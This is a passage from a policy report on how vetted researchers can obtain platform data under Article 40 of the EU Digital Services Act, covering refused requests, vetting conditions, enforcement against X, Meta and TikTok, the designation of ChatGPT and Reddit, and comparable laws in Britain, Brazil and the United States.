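Women wrote 44.4% of the available items and 34.8% of those shown, so their amplification ratio is 0.78, compared with 1.17 for men. Because the team asked only for totals, Meta wouldn't have to reveal anything about individual viewers, which makes the request easier to justify. But to find out whether Meta's predictions caused the gap, the team would also need the ranking scores.

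### Vetting

The only detailed public account of a decision so far concerns a refusal. *If at first you don't succeed*, by two members of a team from two Dutch universities (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026), describes the team's request for TikTok data. The team was studying how hidden influencer marketing and live streams may have boosted candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. It asked for public posts that TikTok's API had failed to return, and for non-public data such as reported content and internal guidelines for moderators. The team applied on 28 October 2025, the day the Commission's application portal opened, and the Irish regulator refused the request on 19 February 2026.

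The request failed five of the seven conditions. The table sets them beside what the Instagram team would need to supply.

| Condition | What the Instagram team would supply | Result of the TikTok request |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation with a research organisation | Proof of employment, in English or Irish | Failed, because the documents were in another language |
| Independence from commercial interests | A detailed statement from each member | Failed |
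| Disclosure of funding | A list of grants | Apparently met |
| Data security, data protection and confidentiality | A security plan and an assessment of the privacy risks | Failed |
| Data and time period necessary and proportionate | A reason for each total and each week | Failed |
| Research on systemic risks in the EU | The discrimination and election risks | Apparently met |
| Free publication of results | A plan for publishing without exposing personal data | Failed |

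The request failed mostly on paperwork and detail, even though two of the team's members had taken part in an earlier pilot of the procedure. The systemic risk condition, which sounds like the hardest, was apparently not the problem. Goanta and Iamnitchi conclude that they had written the equivalent of a grant proposal when they needed a legal application. They advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. Universities that apply together may also need contracts setting out who is liable if data leaks.

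Applying through the Dutch regulator didn't help the team either. EU researchers can apply through their home regulator, which gives an initial assessment, but that assessment doesn't bind the Irish regulator, and the whole procedure falls under Irish administrative law. The Instagram team would also have to convince the regulator in Dublin, even if the German one supported its application.

Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame and think strict checks are justified for such sensitive data. But they applied before the Irish regulator published its guidance for applicants in February 2026, so later teams can avoid some of their mistakes.

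### After approval

The regulator has 80 working days to decide, or about 16 weeks. If it approves the Instagram study, it sends Meta a formal demand for the data, which the Act calls a reasoned request. Meta then has 15 days to ask for changes, and the Act allows only two reasons:

- Meta doesn't have access to the data.
- Supplying it would seriously endanger the security of the service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets.

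Meta would also have to propose another way of giving access. The regulator has 15 days to rule on the proposal. If Meta still objects, the delegated act allows for mediation. Meta could also go to court. The regulator can end the access if the team stops meeting the conditions.

Meta could well succeed here in objecting that it lacks the data, because Instagram assembles an inventory just before it ranks a feed and may not keep a record of every post it considered. The team could ask instead for the ranking scores of posts that users did see, but Meta might call those scores trade secrets. A reasonable compromise would be for Meta to supply average scores for men's and women's posts, or let the team analyse the scores in a clean room.

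Even without mediation, a team could wait about 20 weeks for any data. A researcher who applied when a campaign began would get nothing until after the vote, so the procedure suits studies of past elections better than monitoring of current ones. Weller noted that a team comparing Instagram with TikTok would have to apply separately for each.

### No approvals by September 2026

Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most asked for data from social media platforms. The next day, Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that, according to a Commission official, no researcher had yet obtained access. In mid-September, Weller told the Hamburg conference that regulators still hadn't approved any applications.

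Ten and a half months without an approval is a poor start, but weak evidence that the route can't work. The first applicants had little guidance, and *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, by the Irish law firm Matheson, mentions only one reported refusal. Weller explained that regulators go back to researchers several times before they consider approval. This may spare applicants an outright refusal, but it also adds to the wait.

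Researchers showed interest well before the portal opened, with 116 answering the Irish regulator's survey on the subject in spring 2025. Some barriers are outside the regulators' control. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) describes how researchers often need data access to win a grant, but need a grant to pay for the time and legal help required to apply for access. This problem is most likely to affect junior researchers and those at poorer institutions. Global Partners Digital's *Data Access for Researchers Within Digital Platforms* (2026) also lists slow and complex vetting among the weaknesses of Article 40.

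The public route has produced far more access, though approval rates vary by platform. X rejects about three-quarters of applications and TikTok approves about three-quarters, according to Bruns's notes on a March 2026 talk. These figures come partly from researchers' own reports to the DSA 40 Collaboratory, a tracking project at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, so they may overrepresent people with complaints. Platforms write their own application forms, and Tech Policy Press' *Researcher Access to Platform Data and the DSA* argues that these forms add requirements that aren't in the law.

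### What counts as "data"

Neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data", although all of Article 40 depends on the word. In *Regulating a floating signifier*, Annabell (2026) examines the legal texts, ten submissions from companies and others on the draft delegated act, and the data catalogues that platforms must publish, and argues that companies use the lack of a definition to narrow their obligations.

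Booking.com and Amazon wanted "data" to mean only raw numerical data sets, while X objected to giving access to raw data at all. Meta said platforms shouldn't have to create new data, such as by building software to log something they don't already record. If Meta's view prevails, the Instagram team will get its inventory totals only if Meta already keeps them. Meta's concern about the burden is fair, since logging every post considered for every feed would be an enormous task. But its rule would give platforms a reason not to keep records that might expose them to scrutiny. Regulators could instead ask for a small random sample of feeds, logged for a few weeks, which would be much less work.

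The introduction to the delegated act describes the data more broadly than the companies did. Its examples include users' engagement histories, the results of A/B tests (which show different versions of a feature to different users), and records of changes to moderation systems. A/B test results would be especially valuable for research on bias, because Twitter's study of political amplification relied on a control group that only the company could create.

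The catalogues should tell researchers what they can request. Annabell found that Meta and Google mostly link to data sets and APIs that already exist, while TikTok, Amazon and Temu publish tables made up mostly of numerical measures. Zalando, a German online shop, offers the widest range, including A/B tests and documents about moderation. Weller called the catalogues underdeveloped and superficial, and GESIS plans a public monitor to track them.

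Poor catalogues make the necessity test harder to pass, because researchers must show that they need particular data but may not know what a company records or what it calls it. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) makes this criticism and proposes a mandatory minimum list of data for platforms to make available. The proposal focuses on coordinated propaganda. For research on bias, the most useful entries would be exposure records and a sample of inventories.

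### Privacy law

The GDPR still applies to researchers who obtain personal data under the DSA. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) observes that this slows their work, because they have to spend time explaining why the public interest requires it. Platforms also cite the GDPR as a reason for caution. In October 2025 TikTok told TechInformed that loosening its safeguards would put the DSA and the GDPR "in direct tension".

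The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, could have settled much of this argument. On 17 September 2026 it adopted the final version of the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026). They have separate sections on recommender systems, advertising, minors and risk assessment, but none on researchers' access under Article 40 of the DSA. (One section does deal with an Article 40, but it is the GDPR's, which concerns codes of conduct.)

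The guidelines indirectly strengthen the case for examining how feeds treat people. The board considers that recommending content to someone could in some cases count as an automated "decision" under the GDPR, notably when the consequences for that person are serious, and people have extra rights over such decisions. But the guidelines give little help when a platform's lawyer and a university's lawyer disagree about whether a particular transfer is lawful.

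TikTok's privacy objection is stronger for data about identifiable people than for totals. In the sample request, Meta would supply figures about candidates' posts and nothing about who saw them. A study of whether Instagram treats poor and rich viewers differently would need much more personal data, so the objection would carry more weight.

### The fine on X

The Commission enforces the duty to give researchers access and has penalised one platform so far. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million, in its first decision that a company had broken the DSA. Pingen's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* lists three breaches: X's paid blue checkmark deceived users, its archive of ads was unreliable and incomplete, and it obstructed researchers. X's terms barred researchers from scraping public data, and its official procedure added further hurdles.

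The fine was lower than expected and took no account of Musk's other companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025). The Act allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* reports that X also had 90 working days to deal with the breaches concerning ads and researchers.

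X's remedy is more important for researchers than the fine. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), dated 16 July, records these promises:

- Eligible researchers will get public data free of charge.
- X will screen their applications faster.
- X's terms will no longer forbid eligible researchers to scrape public data.
- X will improve its ad archive and open it to searches through an API.

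Free access could save a team thousands of dollars. The promise on scraping gives EU-focused researchers some of the protection that a US safe harbour would offer. The promise wouldn't help someone studying a US election, because a US election isn't a risk in the EU. It also covers only public data, so it doesn't clearly protect test accounts that record personalised feeds.

In June the European Board for Digital Services, made up of the national regulators, found X's proposed changes partly adequate but the plan as a whole insufficient, mainly because of how X proposed to audit the changes. The Commission accepted the plan anyway, after clarifying several points that X must take into account. X has six months to carry it out. The deadline, mid-January 2027, is more than three years after the public route for researchers began to apply. X must then submit an outside audit.

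Researchers could also try national courts. A German court decision would force X to share data, though X challenged the decision, according to *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*. But Peers points out that EU judges haven't yet clarified whether private parties can enforce the DSA against the largest platforms.

### The cases against Meta and TikTok

On 24 October 2025 the European Commission announced preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had also failed to give researchers adequate access to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). This brought the number of platforms facing such findings to four. According to the Irish Examiner's *EC cites Meta and TikTok for breaching transparency obligations*, the Commission thought that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok may have made requesting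 public data too burdensome.

A preliminary finding is an accusation that the company can answer. Meta disputed this one and pointed to recent changes to its data tools. TikTok replied that it had given almost 1,000 research teams access, which is a substantial number but doesn't address the complaints about missing posts and slow decisions.

Meta settled part of its case on 30 November 2026, when the European Commission made the company's promises about reporting posts and appealing against moderation legally binding (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). The promises don't cover researchers, and the finding on researchers' access remains unresolved (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting*).

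Two related investigations are also open, according to *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Ströbele Romero, 2026), published on 4 December. One concerns how visible Meta makes political content. The other concerns the lack of an effective tool for outsiders to follow public debate and elections in real time, a problem Meta made worse by closing CrowdTangle. The Commission said Meta had not yet made solid enough promises on either.

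### What the Commission can obtain

The Commission can bypass the researchers' routes and demand information from a company under threat of a fine, and platforms must explain their algorithms to regulators. On 6 November 2026 it used its powers against TikTok's feed, the kind of system that researchers find hardest to study. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* sets out the preliminary finding that the company failed to assess and reduce the risk of "rabbit holes", in which a user who interacts with videos about sadness, isolation or body image gets more and more of them.

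A researcher can demonstrate this effect with test accounts, as audits of TikTok have done for political videos, but the accounts show only the system's output. Internal records would be needed to learn whether TikTok had measured the effect, how many real teenagers it reached and which fixes the company had considered. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), which concerns a separate case over scam ads, lists the evidence the European Commission used, including Meta's replies to its requests for information, complaints passed on by national regulators, and publicly available evidence from outside sources.

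That list also shows how academic research can contribute to enforcement. An audit with test accounts might persuade the Commission to request records that the auditors could never get. Researchers rarely benefit in return, however, because they see only what the Commission publishes, while an accused company can examine the Commission's file and respond to it.

The Commission also doesn't have to measure how much more often one group's posts appear than another's, because it needs to show that TikTok didn't assess a risk properly. Regulators therefore can't replace researchers who have their own access, even when both examine the same feed.

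### ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission extended the DSA's duties to three more services, designating the chatbot ChatGPT as a very large search engine and the forum site Reddit and the gaming platform Roblox as very large platforms (European Commission, *Gesetz über digitale Dienste*, 2026). Companies have four months to comply after designation, so the duties should apply from around the end of the year.

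Reddit is the most useful addition for researchers, many of whom moved there from Twitter. From 2027, they should be able to demand Reddit's public data for studies of risks in the EU and apply for records of how it ranks posts and what its moderation systems do.

The law suits ChatGPT less well. Weller found its designation as a search engine odd and explained that the DSA has no category for very large AI services. Article 40(12) works well for sites where people publish things, but ChatGPT's answers are usually visible only to the person who asked, so there may be little public data to request. To find out whether its searches favour some news outlets, a researcher would probably have to send it test questions or use the slower route to non-public data.

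### Britain, Brazil and the United States

No other large jurisdiction has a working equivalent of Article 40(4). The UK has come closest. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave the government power to set up a framework for researchers studying online safety, but the framework doesn't exist yet. Boutopoulou, who led a report for a taskforce of researchers, regulators and funders, proposes setting up an independent body to hold or pass on platform data. This would take years, so the taskforce also wants clearer scraping rules and better data donation systems in the meantime.

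An independent body could spare researchers from negotiating a separate contract for every study, one of the main burdens of the EU system. But the British powers cover research on online safety, so a study of whether job ads reach men and women equally may not qualify. In the EU, researchers could justify such a study by citing the risk of discrimination.

Brazil requires even narrower access. A broad platform bill that included access for academics stalled in Brazil's Congress in 2023. A 2025 law on protecting children online, ECA Digital, requires platforms to give academic institutions free data for research on how their services affect children, but leaves the terms to later regulation. The law wouldn't help someone studying election ads or the delivery of job ads to adults. This is a serious gap, given Brazil's low scores in NetLab's comparison.

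In the United States, senators from both parties have reintroduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, as Boutopoulou notes. Earlier versions, which failed to pass, would have had the National Science Foundation approve research projects and required platforms to supply the data for them. The agency has since begun cancelling grants for research on misinformation, so a researcher who wanted to test a platform for political bias might now worry as much about the agency's decision as about the company's.
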